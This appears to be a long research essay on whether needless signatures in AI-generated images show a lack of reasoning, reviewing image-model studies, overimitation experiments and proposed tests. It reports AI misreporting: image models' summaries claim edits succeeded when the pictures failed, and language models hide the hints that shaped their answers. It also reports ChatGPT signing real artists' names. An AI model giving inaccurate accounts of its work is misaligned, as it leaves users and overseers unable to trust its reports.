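A better score with thinking switched on doesn't show that the renderer carried out a plan, because the text could help by being longer, naming the right object or setting out a composition. To separate these explanations, *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) replaces the reasoning with other text and keeps the generator, prompt and starting noise fixed. The study used 215 prompts that describe something without naming it, and a vision-language model scored each picture from 0 to 2.

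BAGEL scored 0.87 with no reasoning. Adding its own reasoning, about 131 words, raised that score by 0.40, while adding the same amount of empty photographic advice (such as "The lighting is soft and even") lowered it by 0.05. A 30-word sentence from a separate language model, naming the subject and a few details, raised it by 0.34, about as much as BAGEL's own reasoning. When the generator drew the right thing unaided, its reasoning had no measurable effect (−0.07 ± 0.07).

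The other two systems gave much the same result, including T2I-R1, which was trained to reason before drawing. In the third system, a language model wrote the plans for SDXL, whose text encoder reads only 77 tokens, but the median plan was 117 tokens long. When the researchers cut each plan off near the limit, 272 of 286 pictures were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. If the planner's remark about signatures was in the part that was cut off, it had no effect on the picture.

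Xu and colleagues conclude that the renderer uses the reasoning as a description of what to draw, not as a plan to carry out. They add that the reasoning is still necessary, because someone or something has to solve the riddle before the answer can go into the description. This fits the results from BAGEL's erasers and cats, where writing out the reasoning supplied the missing answer.

A retirement card poses a different problem because the user names everything it should show, and the renderer can presumably draw it. To be useful, the planner would have to instruct the renderer to leave something out, so the average gains above are weak evidence of whether that would work.

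### Asking for nothing in the corner

A second experiment by Xu and colleagues was closer to the signature case. They wrote 20 short prompts, such as "A photo of a kitchen windowsill", with plans that added four details: the colour of one object, the number of another, which of two objects was on the left, and an object that should be absent. They made three pictures for each version. The table shows how often BAGEL got each detail right.

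| Detail | Not mentioned | In the plan | In the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| Number | 18% | 35% | 43% |
| Left or right | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Absence | 83% | 70% | 73% |

Colours carried over into the picture, but numbers mostly didn't. BAGEL had done better at drawing the right number of erasers, perhaps because the number was the whole request rather than a detail in a larger scene. Writing that there was no cat on the windowsill worked, if anything, worse than not mentioning cats. The researchers call negation counterproductive, but with 20 scenes the evidence of harm is weak (p = 0.09 for the plan and 0.38 for the prompt), so it is safer to conclude that the instruction didn't help. T2I-R1 showed no difference.

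The plan's sentence about the cat did reach the renderer, because cats appeared 37 percentage points more often when the researchers changed it to say that a cat was clearly visible. BAGEL responded to the word "cat" but at best unreliably to the "no". This supports Bian and colleagues' method of rewriting negative instructions to describe what should be there instead.

When BAGEL generated its own plans for the 20 scenes, only three mentioned anything that should be absent. Most of the plans were general remarks about style. Such plans would probably not mention signatures, regardless of what the model could have answered if asked about them.

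These results come from small or older generators. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, which scored perfectly on the clocks, follows details far better than BAGEL. The forbidden objects were also fairly uncommon, appearing in 17% of BAGEL's pictures when the plan didn't mention them. In a style that usually includes a signature, signatures may be harder to suppress, or the instruction may have a larger effect because there are more of them to prevent.

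None of these studies measured unrequested marks. The closest substitute is the absent objects, which were ordinary things like cats and bottles that the researchers chose in advance.

### Seven apples

Another test is to compare the account of a picture in Nano Banana Pro's summaries with the picture itself. Tang and colleagues spent over $4,000 on 28,000 images to do this. They started from 13 AI-generated pictures, asked for an edit, fed the result back in and repeated this 100 times, each time in a new session. Most often, they asked for an exact copy.

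The copies soon deteriorated. Visible noise built up within about five to ten steps, and the model became worse at following simple instructions. The summaries usually reported success anyway, even when the picture had failed completely. (The researchers give examples of this and not a failure rate.)

In one series, the model had to add one apple to a table at each step. When there were seven apples, the summary gave the correct count and confirmed a new total of eight, but the picture still had seven. The same thing happened at three consecutive steps. At the next step, the model added a whole row.

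The summary contained the correct target, so the failure occurred somewhere between the plan and the finished image. The model then failed to catch the error in its evaluation. It may have miscounted what was in the picture, or it may have taken the number eight from the instruction without counting, and the summary would read the same either way.

In another series, an animation character had four eye colours, but soon only red and blue remained. This time the summary also mentioned only red and blue, so the mistake may have begun with the model's reading of the original. A renderer that followed that reading would still have produced the wrong eyes. The same system can therefore go wrong at different points, and the finished picture alone doesn't show where the error began.

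The summaries also first mentioned the noise long after people could easily see it, on average between step 20 and step 37, depending on the picture. When the researchers asked the model to remove noise, the summaries described attempts to do so, but the picture kept its green tint. This decay doesn't require reasoning, since pictures from Nano Banana 2 without reasoning and from two open models also degraded, though differently for each model.

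If OpenAI's launch post is right, Images 2.5 may have less trouble with repeated edits. But that improvement could come from more accurate copying, even if the model is no better at checking its copies.

### When the picture is wrong, and when the reader is

In *Reasoning with Image Generation*, Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead used image generators to help a language model reason. Given two photographs of a room, for example, the language model prompts the generator to draw a floor plan, then uses the plan to answer a question about where the furniture is. The final answer is in words, but the method depends on the generator drawing what the prompt describes.

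The researchers checked 120 of the generated images by hand, about 20 from each of six tasks, and judged 75% faithful to the request. The final answer was right 87% of the time when the image was faithful and 43% of the time when it wasn't. They divide the failures into two main kinds. In generator failures, the image is wrong, as when a floor plan puts the furniture in the wrong places. In language-model failures, the image is correct, but the language model misreads it or reasons badly from it.

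If each image belonged to a different question, these percentages work out to about 29 wrong answers, 17 after an unfaithful image and 12 after a faithful one. The unfaithful image may not have caused all 17 errors, because a hard question can make both the generator and the language model fail. The floor-plan task provides better evidence that the images matter. When the system generated ten images and kept the most faithful one, accuracy rose from 51% to 59% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model, and from 42% to 54% with a smaller open model.

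This division leaves out a possibility that is important for signatures, which is that an image can be faithful to a bad request. Another result from Singhi and colleagues shows how much the request matters. In one task, the language model had to follow dashed lines from numbers to letters. Without generated images, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 71.5% right. With access to Nano Banana Pro but no advice on what to ask for, it got 72.8%. When the researchers gave it examples of how to ask for the dashed lines to be redrawn as solid ones, it got 89% with the same renderer.

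### Four places where a needless signature can arise

A signature may appear on the retirement card because the plan included it, because the plan didn't address signatures, or because the renderer added one that the plan ruled out. If the system also checks its pictures, the check failed to catch the signature.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs the exact text that the renderer received. If it includes "signed in the lower right", the planner specified the signature. The investigator can then delete those words and have the renderer redraw the card from the same starting noise. If the signature disappears, the words caused it, and if it stays, the renderer would have drawn it without them.

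If the text doesn't mention signatures, the planner's reasoning may never have covered them, or it may have concluded that the card needed no signature and left that out of the text. Only the full reasoning could show which. But the investigator can ask the planner whether the card should be signed. If the output is that a retirement card shouldn't carry a stranger's name, the planner could make the inference but didn't use it. The investigator can also add a phrase about blank paper in the corner. If the signatures stop, the renderer was able to leave them out and lacked only the instruction.

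If a signature appears even though the text asks for a blank corner, that suggests the renderer is the source, provided that the instruction reached it. With SDXL, the investigator would first have to check that the instruction fell within the 77-token limit. One picture isn't enough to settle the question. Suppose 70 of 100 cards are signed when the text doesn't mention signatures, 68 when it includes "no signature" and 6 when it asks for blank paper. The renderer can then follow the plan only in some wordings, and a planner that chose the wrong wording is partly responsible for the signatures.

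The investigator needs the final check's verdict and criteria. A check that only looks for policy violations hasn't failed if it passes a harmless scribble. If the check was supposed to compare the card with its purpose, the investigator can show the checking model the same picture and ask whether it contains a signature. If the model finds one, it probably wasn't looking for one before. Even a check with a clear target misses some cases. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, the image check missed 13% of the forbidden pictures from instant mode and 23% of those from thinking mode.

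Users of ChatGPT or Nano Banana Pro can't do most of this, because they don't see the text that reaches the renderer, if there is any. They see at most a reasoning summary, which is weak evidence of what caused the image. A summary leaves things out, so the full reasoning may mention signatures even if the summary doesn't. The full reasoning may also contain sentences that had no effect on the image, like the end of a plan that SDXL never processed. The summary can also describe the image incorrectly, as it did with the eighth apple.

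When a model's summary mentions a blank corner but the card it draws has a signature there, the summary still suggests that the plan correctly included the blank corner. To test whether this part of the plan ever controls the signature, someone has to change only that part and see whether the corner changes.

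## Does a needless signature show an absence of reasoning?

Many people who see the signed retirement card would say that whatever drew it wasn't thinking. Their argument might go like this:

1. The signature has no function in this picture.
2. Anyone who reasoned about the task would leave out a mark that has no function.
3. The system put the signature in.
4. So the system did not reason about the task.

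The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. But the conclusion is about a single picture, and doesn't by itself show that image models can't reason. It doesn't show that the model retrieved the picture either, because a system that only completes patterns also doesn't reason about the task.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form for signatures, but researchers have made a similar one about classifiers, programs that label pictures. A very slight change to a photograph of an orange can make a classifier label it a power drill. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) quotes researchers who took errors like this as evidence of "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines". Firestone replies that two systems can know much the same things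 and still behave very differently, because different obstacles stop them from showing what they know.

### Does the signature have a function?

The answer depends on the mark. A stock agency's watermark is meant to stop people from using a preview they haven't paid for, so it is useless to almost everyone on a newly generated picture. A red seal can help balance an ink painting, and some people who ask for such a painting would miss the seal if it were left out. A cartoonist's signature makes a drawing look as if it came from a magazine, which may be what the user wants.

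An invented name makes a cartoon look authentic as well as a real one does. Someone designing a fake magazine for a film would want signed cartoons in it, and would make up the cartoonists' names. Using Loper's name only adds a false attribution. So the premise that the mark has no function is fairly safe for watermarks and real names, but weaker for seals and invented names.

The system also has to guess what the user wants. Let p be the probability that the user wants a signature, b the benefit of including one if so, and c the cost if not. Including it is the better guess when

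p × b > (1 − p) × c, that is, when p > c / (b + c)

If an unwanted signature does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should sign only when p, the probability that the signature is wanted, is above 80%. Even then, up to a fifth of the signatures could be unwanted without any mistake in the reasoning. This is a decent defence of signing a cartoon that someone requested in a magazine's style without stating a purpose. It doesn't help much with the retirement card, where p is small, and it ignores the harm to the cartoonist.

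### The case for the sceptic

The sceptic's better complaint is that the signature can be misleading, not just superfluous. A signature identifies who made a picture, and Deck's article, quoted by The Daily Cartoonist, calls cartoonists' signatures "more than a byline". Loper's name on a cartoon that Loper didn't draw therefore misleads viewers. Someone who understood signatures might add a decorative squiggle by oversight, but would be unlikely to write a stranger's name that way. ChatGPT has signed pictures with the names of more than 15 artists who didn't make them. The sceptic concludes that the model has learned what a signature looks like and where it goes, but not what it is for.

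Someone who writes another person's name may still understand what signatures are for. May (2026), in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, uses the language of forgery, and a forger knows what a signature is for. But a forger has something to gain from the false name, and neither the Parton fan nor OpenAI had any obvious use for Loper's name.

A better reply is that the training images could hardly have taught the rule that the sceptic has in mind. Consider two rules: "sign with the name of whoever made the picture" and "sign with a name that suits the picture". For published cartoons they nearly always give the same answer, because the person whose name suits the drawing is the person who drew it. They come apart when the model itself makes the picture, and its training data contain few such cases, if any. A model could therefore learn a good deal about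 signatures, including which names belong to which styles of drawing, and still put Loper's name on its own work. (Nobody seems to have checked whether the names on ChatGPT's cartoons match the styles they appear under.)

This explains the error but doesn't remove it. To follow the rule about makers, a system has to take into account that the picture is its own and not Loper's, and no such consideration determined what went in the corner of the Parton cartoon. The sceptic is probably right about whatever drew the signature, but the system as a whole may still have the knowledge, since any good language model can explain what a signature is for. The sceptic may fairly answer that this knowledge isn't worth much if it never affects the drawing, but one cartoon can't show that it never does.

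### People who copy useless steps

The premise that anyone who reasoned would leave out the useless mark applies to people too, and psychologists have tested something close to it. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator removed a bolt on top, poked a stick into the hole it covered, then opened a door at the front and pulled out the reward with the stick. Poking the stick into the top hole was useless because the hole led only to a barrier. The barrier was visible in a clear version of the box but hidden in an opaque one.

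Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda took part. Six started with the opaque box, and a median of 59% of their pokes went into the useless top hole. This fell to 6% when they moved on to the clear box. The other six started with the clear box and mostly ignored the top hole from the beginning.

Sixteen children, about four years old on average, then took the same test with a sticker as the reward. Because other children in a pilot study had said that the game was about copying, the experimenter left the room during each attempt and told the children that they could do whatever they thought necessary. They still copied the useless steps with both boxes. The argument about signatures would imply that the chimpanzees reasoned about the clear box and the children didn't.

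Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named this behaviour in *The hidden structure of overimitation* and tried hard to stop it. They first trained children aged three to five to spot useless actions. The experimenter might tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then ask which actions had been necessary. Children who recognised that the feather was unnecessary got plenty of praise. Immediately afterwards, the experimenter used both useful and useless actions to get a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, then left the child alone with the object.

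The children performed the useless actions much more often than a control group that hadn't seen the demonstration. Their odds of doing so were 147, 22 and 5 times as high on the three objects. Children who had been best at spotting useless actions in training copied just as much as the rest.

Next, the experimenter pretended that the study was over and, apparently in a rush, asked each child to check whether an assistant had put the turtles back. On two of the objects, the children still copied about as often as before. On the third they copied less, but still about four times as often as the control group. With 29 new children, the experimenter warned that some of the coming actions might be "silly and extra" and told the children to leave those out. Lyons and colleagues report that this made no difference, although so small a group could hide a moderate effect. (On one of the two objects,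 the test statistic corresponds to p ≈ 0.10.)

Separating the two halves of the last object did reduce the copying. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and a useful action on the other. When a connector joined the halves, many children copied both actions. When the halves stood apart, the useless action could not have affected the turtle, and the children copied it no more often than a control group did.

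Lyons and colleagues conclude that children treat an adult's deliberate actions as evidence of how an object works, and so believe that a useless step is necessary. On this account, the children reason from a false belief. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, found evidence against this account. They gave familiar objects, which left little room for misunderstanding, to 94 children aged five to eight and asked how sensible the actions were. Children who copied a needless action rated it as more irrational than did children who left it out, so they seem to have copied it despite knowing it was pointless.

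Another explanation, among several that Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) discuss, is that children think the demonstration shows how the task should be done, and that leaving out a step is a mistake. This explanation fits signatures most closely, because someone who learned to draw magazine cartoons from published ones might think a name in the corner is part of drawing them properly.

Overimitation, the copying of useless steps, persists into adulthood. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate, posing as a visitor, open it with some useless steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all the useless steps, without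 knowing they were in an experiment.

Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues point out in *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies, that playful laboratory studies may still exaggerate how often children overimitate in daily life. A child may copy everything just to show the experimenter that they were paying attention. The reviewers also conclude that overimitation varies with the situation and is normally useful, because people often have to learn procedures whose purpose they can't see.

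These experiments show that the premise doesn't hold for everyone who can reason. They don't make it more likely that an image model reasons, because the explanations for the children's behaviour may not apply to a network trained on captioned pictures.

### Writing that the painter couldn't read

Artists have also added marks only for how they look. In 1887, Vincent van Gogh painted copies of two Hiroshige prints, one of a flowering plum orchard and one of a bridge in the rain, and added borders filled with Japanese characters taken from other prints. He couldn't read Japanese, but the characters made the paintings look more Japanese. If a generated picture had such a border, someone might well take it as proof that the model didn't know what writing is for.

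Italian painters of the fifteenth century, such as Gentile da Fabriano, decorated haloes and the hems of the Virgin Mary's robes with letters that resemble Arabic but mostly spell nothing. The painters knew the script from imported textiles and metalwork, and it probably suggested luxury or the Holy Land to their customers. We can infer from the nonsense letters that a painter couldn't read Arabic, but not that the painter couldn't reason about altarpieces.

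The stray signature may show a similarly limited ignorance. But Gentile's letters served a purpose for his patrons, even though they failed as writing. Loper's name on a colleague's retirement card has no purpose for anyone, so the comparison better fits seals and invented signatures in a requested style.

### Dropping the mark when the purpose changes

People can usually explain what a signature is, and they leave it out when the purpose of the picture changes. Van Gogh copied Japanese characters into the borders of some paintings but left them out of hundreds of others. Someone who copied a cartoonist's signature for practice wouldn't add it to a birthday card for their mother.

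The ability to explain no longer distinguishes people much from models, since language models can explain too. It also doesn't guarantee that people will behave correctly. The children in the study by Lyons and colleagues could call the feather useless and then, a few minutes later, copy an equally useless action on a new object.

It matters more whether the behaviour changes with the purpose. The children stopped copying once the two halves of the object stood apart, so their copying depended on whether the step could matter. If a generator's signatures likewise disappeared whenever the request gave a clear enough reason against them, a stray signature on an image made from a vague request would look much more like overimitation. We can't tell from the cases collected so far, because nobody has varied the purpose while keeping everything else the same.

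### What a system knows and what it does

Firestone answers the argument from strange errors with a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip, whereas someone who speaks only English can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

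When psychologists show babies a puppet show in which an object floats in the air, the babies stare at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. The equivalent in an image system would be a renderer that puts a signature in the corner whatever the plan contains.

Distinguishing between the planner and the renderer is risky because it always leaves an excuse for failure, and someone who keeps adding excuses can credit any system with any ability. They can blame a signature on the card on a clumsy renderer. If the renderer can draw a blank corner on request, they can say the planner phrased the instruction badly, and if the phrasing was fine, they can say the request was ambiguous.

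Firestone suggests removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but they have the wrong vocal tract for English. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

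Some machine failures have persisted under the same treatment. In a study that Firestone describes, researchers trained nine image classifiers of a kind then common to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All nine did little better than guessing. People need about six examples to learn one of these same-different problems, but the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. Blurry vision couldn't explain this, and neither could a restricted choice of labels, since people and networks had the same two.

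Another of Firestone's examples is less convincing. Many classifiers rely on texture, so they label a cat as an elephant if the picture gives it an elephant's skin. When researchers trained classifiers on pictures in which texture was no guide, the classifiers used shape instead. Firestone takes this to show that such networks could use shape all along and hadn't needed to. But the retraining changed the networks, so it shows only that a network of this design can learn to use shape. Likewise, if a future version of ChatGPT stops signing retirement cards after further training, that won't show what the 2026 version was capable of.

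Critics can err by comparing a machine with an ideal person. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", judging others against an inflated picture of human ability. Real people make similar mistakes, such as sending a letter with the previous client's name still in the template. A fair comparison would be to ask illustrators for a magazine-style cartoon, without letting them ask questions, and count how many add a made-up signature. I expect a few would, but hardly any would sign as Loper.

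### How much one signed card can establish

A needless signature is good evidence that the system did not use the picture's purpose to decide what to put in that corner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system mistakenly signs 10% of cards when it has worked out their purpose and 80% when it hasn't. A signed card is then eight times as likely if the system did not work out that card's purpose. If we thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand, we should now be 89% sure that it didn't. The signature is much weaker evidence about what the system can do.

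Now compare a system that can never work out the purpose with one that can but does so only half the time. The able system signs

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80% = 45%

of its cards, and the unable one 80%. A single signed card is only 80/45, or about 1.8, times as likely from the unable system, which moves us from 50% to 64%.

Ten signed cards in a row would be over 300 times as likely from the unable system as from the able one, so repeated failures can be strong evidence of inability. This holds only if each card is an independent chance to get it right. If the renderer signs every cartoon regardless of its instructions, both systems will produce ten signed cards, and the cards won't help tell them apart.

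*Performance and Competence*, a blog post about an interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports his view that one impressive performance is good evidence of many related abilities in a person, but not in a machine. The same should apply to failures. If a colleague signed a retirement card with a stranger's name, we would worry about their grasp of much else, because these abilities tend to go together in people. An image system may make this mistake and still be very good at tasks that seem to require the same understanding.

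### Unsigned cards need the same scrutiny

Correct pictures can also mislead about whether a model reasons. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that successfully recognised skin cancer in photographs but used the presence of a ruler as an important cue. Photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Another system did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another by using keywords that happened to correlate with the right answers.

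The word "card" might lead a model to leave the signature off the retirement card, much as "clip art" in a caption could. If the model did so only because printed greetings cards seldom have signatures, it might still sign a cartoon for a slide in the farewell speech.

An unsigned card also means little if the system rarely signs cartoons anyway. In the invented example above, the unable system leaves 20% of its cards unsigned and the able one 55%, so the able system is 2.75 times as likely to leave a card unsigned. Suppose instead that a system signs 5% of cards when it hasn't worked out their purpose and 1% when it has. The unable system then leaves 95% unsigned and the able one 97%, so an unsigned card is almost no evidence of which system drew it.

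## An experiment that could tell retrieval from inference

A single card, signed or unsigned, is weak evidence until we know what the same system draws for other purposes. The proposed experiment varies style and purpose separately and counts the marks. It combines methods that researchers have already used on language and image models. Its rates and results are invented, except those attributed to a named study.

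### Four versions of each picture

Red seals are common on Chinese ink paintings and very rare on photographs. An official document may also need a seal, while a classroom illustration doesn't. Combining the two styles with the two purposes gives four versions of one scene, such as a village by a river. The scene can be an ink painting or a photograph, and either can be made as a document that an office must seal or as an illustration for a lesson.

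The prompt never mentions seals, stamps or signatures. It gives only the purpose, for example:

- Document: "A film prop. In the scene, a clerk accepts this sheet as the one the magistrate issued."
- Classroom: "For a worksheet on which nine-year-olds label the river, the bridge and the houses."

The classroom ink painting and the document photograph are the most informative versions because predictions based on style differ from those based on purpose. A seal on the ink-painted document is less informative because it fits every explanation.

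| | Ink, document | Ink, classroom | Photo, document | Photo, classroom | Seals compared with real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 40% | 40% | 2% | 2% | Same seals in the same places as on one known painting |
| Pattern completion | 75% | 75% | 5% | 5% | Typical painters' seals with no single source |
| Task inference | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% | A seal that suits the invented office |

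Retrieval and pattern completion both predict that the rate of seals depends on the style, so distinguishing them takes more than the rates alone, such as a comparison of the generated seals with real ones. Retrieval should also put seals on nearly every picture of some scenes and almost none of others, because copying depends on how closely the prompt's wording matches particular captions.

### How many pictures

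Suppose a system seals 80% of the ink-painted documents and 60% of the ink-painted worksheets. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 105

images, or 420 for all four. (1.96 and 1.28 are the standard normal values for the 5% level and 90% power.)

These images shouldn't all come from one prompt, since the result would hold only for that prompt. For each kind, fifteen purposes with seven scenes apiece would also give 105 images. But images that share a purpose will tend to give similar results. If the correlation between those results is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.6, to 168 images, or 24 purposes with seven scenes each.

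Now suppose the rates come out at 80% and 60% for ink paintings and 25% and 5% for photographs. In a simple model, the purpose decides whether there is a seal in a share d of the pictures, and in the rest habit adds one at a rate h that depends on the style:

document rate = d + (1 − d)h

classroom rate = (1 − d)h

The difference between the two rates, d, is 20% in both styles. Habit then accounts for seals on 75% of the remaining ink paintings (0.60 / 0.80) and 6% of the remaining photographs (0.05 / 0.80). Such a system would follow the purpose in one picture out of five and the style most of the time. With 105 independent images per version, the 95% interval for the difference in ink paintings is roughly 8 to 32 points, so the share that follows the purpose could be much smaller or larger.

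### A rule that no training image follows

The idea of keeping a skill fixed while changing the conditions comes from research on language models. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in a usual and an altered form. For instance, 35 + 46 is 81 in base ten but 82 in base nine. The models also got an easier question, such as which number comes next in base nine, to check that they had understood the altered condition.

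The models mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks but much worse than on the usual ones. They were also better at addition in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but less common in text. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. Their findings about the models of 2023 are now out of date, but the method is still useful.

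The closest successor for images is *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 510 tasks. Many of its prompts define a new rule that the model has to apply, such as that a plain blue square means "remove this object". On rules defined through symbols, Nano Banana Pro scored 71 out of 100 for following the rule, and BAGEL scored 30. When the new rule contradicted common sense, for example by making an object's weight depend on its colour, the scores fell to 53 and 22.

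An and colleagues also turned the tasks into multiple-choice questions about what the picture should show. The models often chose the right description of a picture they had failed to draw. But An and colleagues explain the failures inconsistently. In the abstract, they attribute them to limited comprehension of the context, while in their discussion of these questions they attribute them to the step from comprehension to drawing.

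For marks, the invented rule could be that painters in a certain province put a small green triangle in the top left corner of any picture they copied from another picture, and leave the corner bare when they worked from life. The prompt would illustrate the rule with two landscapes and then request something new, such as a harbour by a painter who never left the capital and owned a postcard of the coast, or a portrait of a miller's daughter who sat for the painter on three mornings. Neither request contains the word "copied", so the system has to work out which picture needs the triangle.

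Half the runs should reverse the rule, so that a system that adds a triangle to everything is right only half the time. As controls, the researchers also need to ask the system in words whether the harbour picture should have a triangle and, separately, to request a triangle outright. If a system passes both controls but still gets the pictures wrong, it can apply the rule in words and draw the mark, but it doesn't apply the rule when making pictures.

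Neither copying a training image nor the frequency of green triangles can explain success on this test. But the prompt states the rule, which makes the task easier than the one with the seals, where the system has to infer that a mark matters without being told. A system could therefore pass this test and still put a stranger's signature on a retirement card.

### With and without thinking

Repeating the four versions with thinking on and off takes 840 images. If the purpose affects the seals only when thinking is on, the model probably makes the inference in its written reasoning. If the purpose has no effect in either mode, the written reasoning may still have been right.

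*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why the experiment needs a third condition. The study tested eight open models on prompts that imply a picture without describing it. Each model drew with the prompt alone, with its full written reasoning, and with only the final description from that reasoning. BAGEL drew the right picture 6.6% of the time with the prompt alone, 17.8% with the full reasoning and 62.6% with only the final description. All eight models did best with only the final description.

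The reasoning was mostly right, at 93.4% for BAGEL. Length wasn't the main problem either, because repeating the final description eight times lowered BAGEL's score by only six points. Yang and colleagues suspect that leftover material from the prompt and the intermediate steps interferes with the drawing. For example, a planner might write that a magistrate's document would need a seal but a worksheet doesn't, and the renderer might then draw a seal on the worksheet because the word "seal" appeared. Adding a condition that draws from the final description alone would show whether this happens, and would bring the total to 1,260 images.

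### Editing the plan

Researchers can also edit the plan, keep everything else the same and check whether the picture follows.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, did this with GoT-R1, an open model that lists the objects and gives each a box marking its position before it draws. With unaltered plans, 94% of the pictures had the planned layout. When Gonuguntla swapped the two boxes in the plan and left the user's prompt alone, the share of pictures that matched the prompt's layout fell from 75% to 48%. Swapping two colours in the plan also moved the colours in many of the pictures.

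This result and the seemingly opposite one from Yang and colleagues are probably both correct for the models tested, but neither should be assumed to hold for other systems. GoT-R1's plans contain coordinates, and its training rewarded pictures that followed the plan.

For the seals, two different edits would answer two different questions:

- **Change the reason.** Where the planner has written that the sheet is for a worksheet, replace this with the magistrate's office and let the planner continue. If the rest of the plan now includes a seal, the planner uses the purpose.
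- **Change the conclusion.** Leave the reason alone and replace "blank paper in the lower corner" with "a red seal in the lower corner". If the seal appears, the renderer uses the plan.

The first edit has a precedent in language models. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a hint at the start of a model's reasoning, so that the model continues as if it had written the hint. The hints changed the answers, but when the researchers asked about the change, the models generally didn't disclose the cause. So asking a planner why it left out the seal can't replace the edit.

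The second edit has to cover every mention of the corner. Gonuguntla found that when the boxes contradicted the prose around them, the model duplicated objects or fused them, in one case into a hybrid of a man and a giraffe. A half-edited plan could produce a strange mark that neither version described. As controls, the researchers should also pass unedited plans through the same software and make equally long edits to something irrelevant, such as the weather.

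### Asking the system to criticise its own picture

Some systems already include such a step. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model makes a rough draft, lists where the draft departs from the prompt, and passes the draft and the list to a diffusion model for the final picture.

In this test, the system receives its own picture and the original request, and answers an open question about whether anything in the picture makes it unsuitable for its purpose. The question mustn't mention seals. A pointed question ("Is there a seal, and should there be?") comes later, in a separate session, to check whether the system can detect the mark at all.

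The system's criticism may describe the request instead of the picture, as when Nano Banana Pro's summary reported an eighth apple. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) checks for this with edited pictures. In this experiment, the researchers would paint out the seal in a copy of each classroom picture and ask the system to criticize both versions. If it objects to a seal in 70 of 100 originals and 10 of 100 edited copies, it is mostly responding to the picture. If it objects in 70 originals and 65 copies, it is mostly guessing from the request what might be wrong.

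A correct criticism may not lead to a correct picture. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade et al., 2026) tested criticism and repair separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures with errors such as missing objects and wrong colours. A general vision-language model identified the right error in 39% of the faulty pictures. Even with correct instructions, worked out from the benchmark's own verdicts, the editing model failed to repair 61% of these pictures.

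Agarwal and colleagues also tried a generic instruction that quoted the prompt and told the editor to make the picture match. It repaired slightly more pictures than the vision-language model's criticism did (246 against 226) but spoiled more correct ones (63 against 23). So if a seal disappears after self-criticism, the researchers should check whether it also disappears after a plain request to try again.

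If the system is a good critic, it can recognise the mistake, so an inability to recognise it doesn't explain why the system made it. This still doesn't show that the system reasoned about the seal while drawing.

### Training without some of the signatures

Researchers can also change an open model's training data. They could collect a large set of signed cartoons, choose half of the artists at random, paint out those artists' signatures and train a model from scratch on the edited set. Then they would request cartoons that resemble the work of the artists whose signatures were removed.

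A model that retrieves these artists' drawings should reproduce their blank corners, whereas one that has learned to sign cartoons in general should sign many of its imitations anyway, with other artists' names or blends of names. Signatures would therefore be strong evidence against retrieval of whole drawings. Blank corners would be harder to interpret, because the model may only have learned that drawings in this style are unsigned.

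The comparison needs a second model trained on the unaltered cartoons. It also needs a third trained on cartoons with repairs of the same size away from the signature, in case the repairs leave a trace that the model learns.

This would take a lot of computing time, but it is possible. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on 9.11 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. Training took 11,432 hours on A100 chips, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so three such models would take about 34,000 hours. The filter missed some art, which appeared in about 0.7% of a sample of 10,000 photographs. That rate would mean roughly 65,000 such photographs in the whole set. They may matter, because Ren and colleagues could then teach the model an artist's style from nine to 50 paintings.

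Deleting whole pictures, as they did, would be wrong for this purpose, because it would remove the cartoons along with the signatures. Developers have found two other ways to keep marked pictures:

- According to the *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), about 35% of the original data for ByteDance's image model had watermarks, overlaid text or similar defects. A detector now locates the defects, and if they cover less than 20% of the picture, training ignores the error in those areas.
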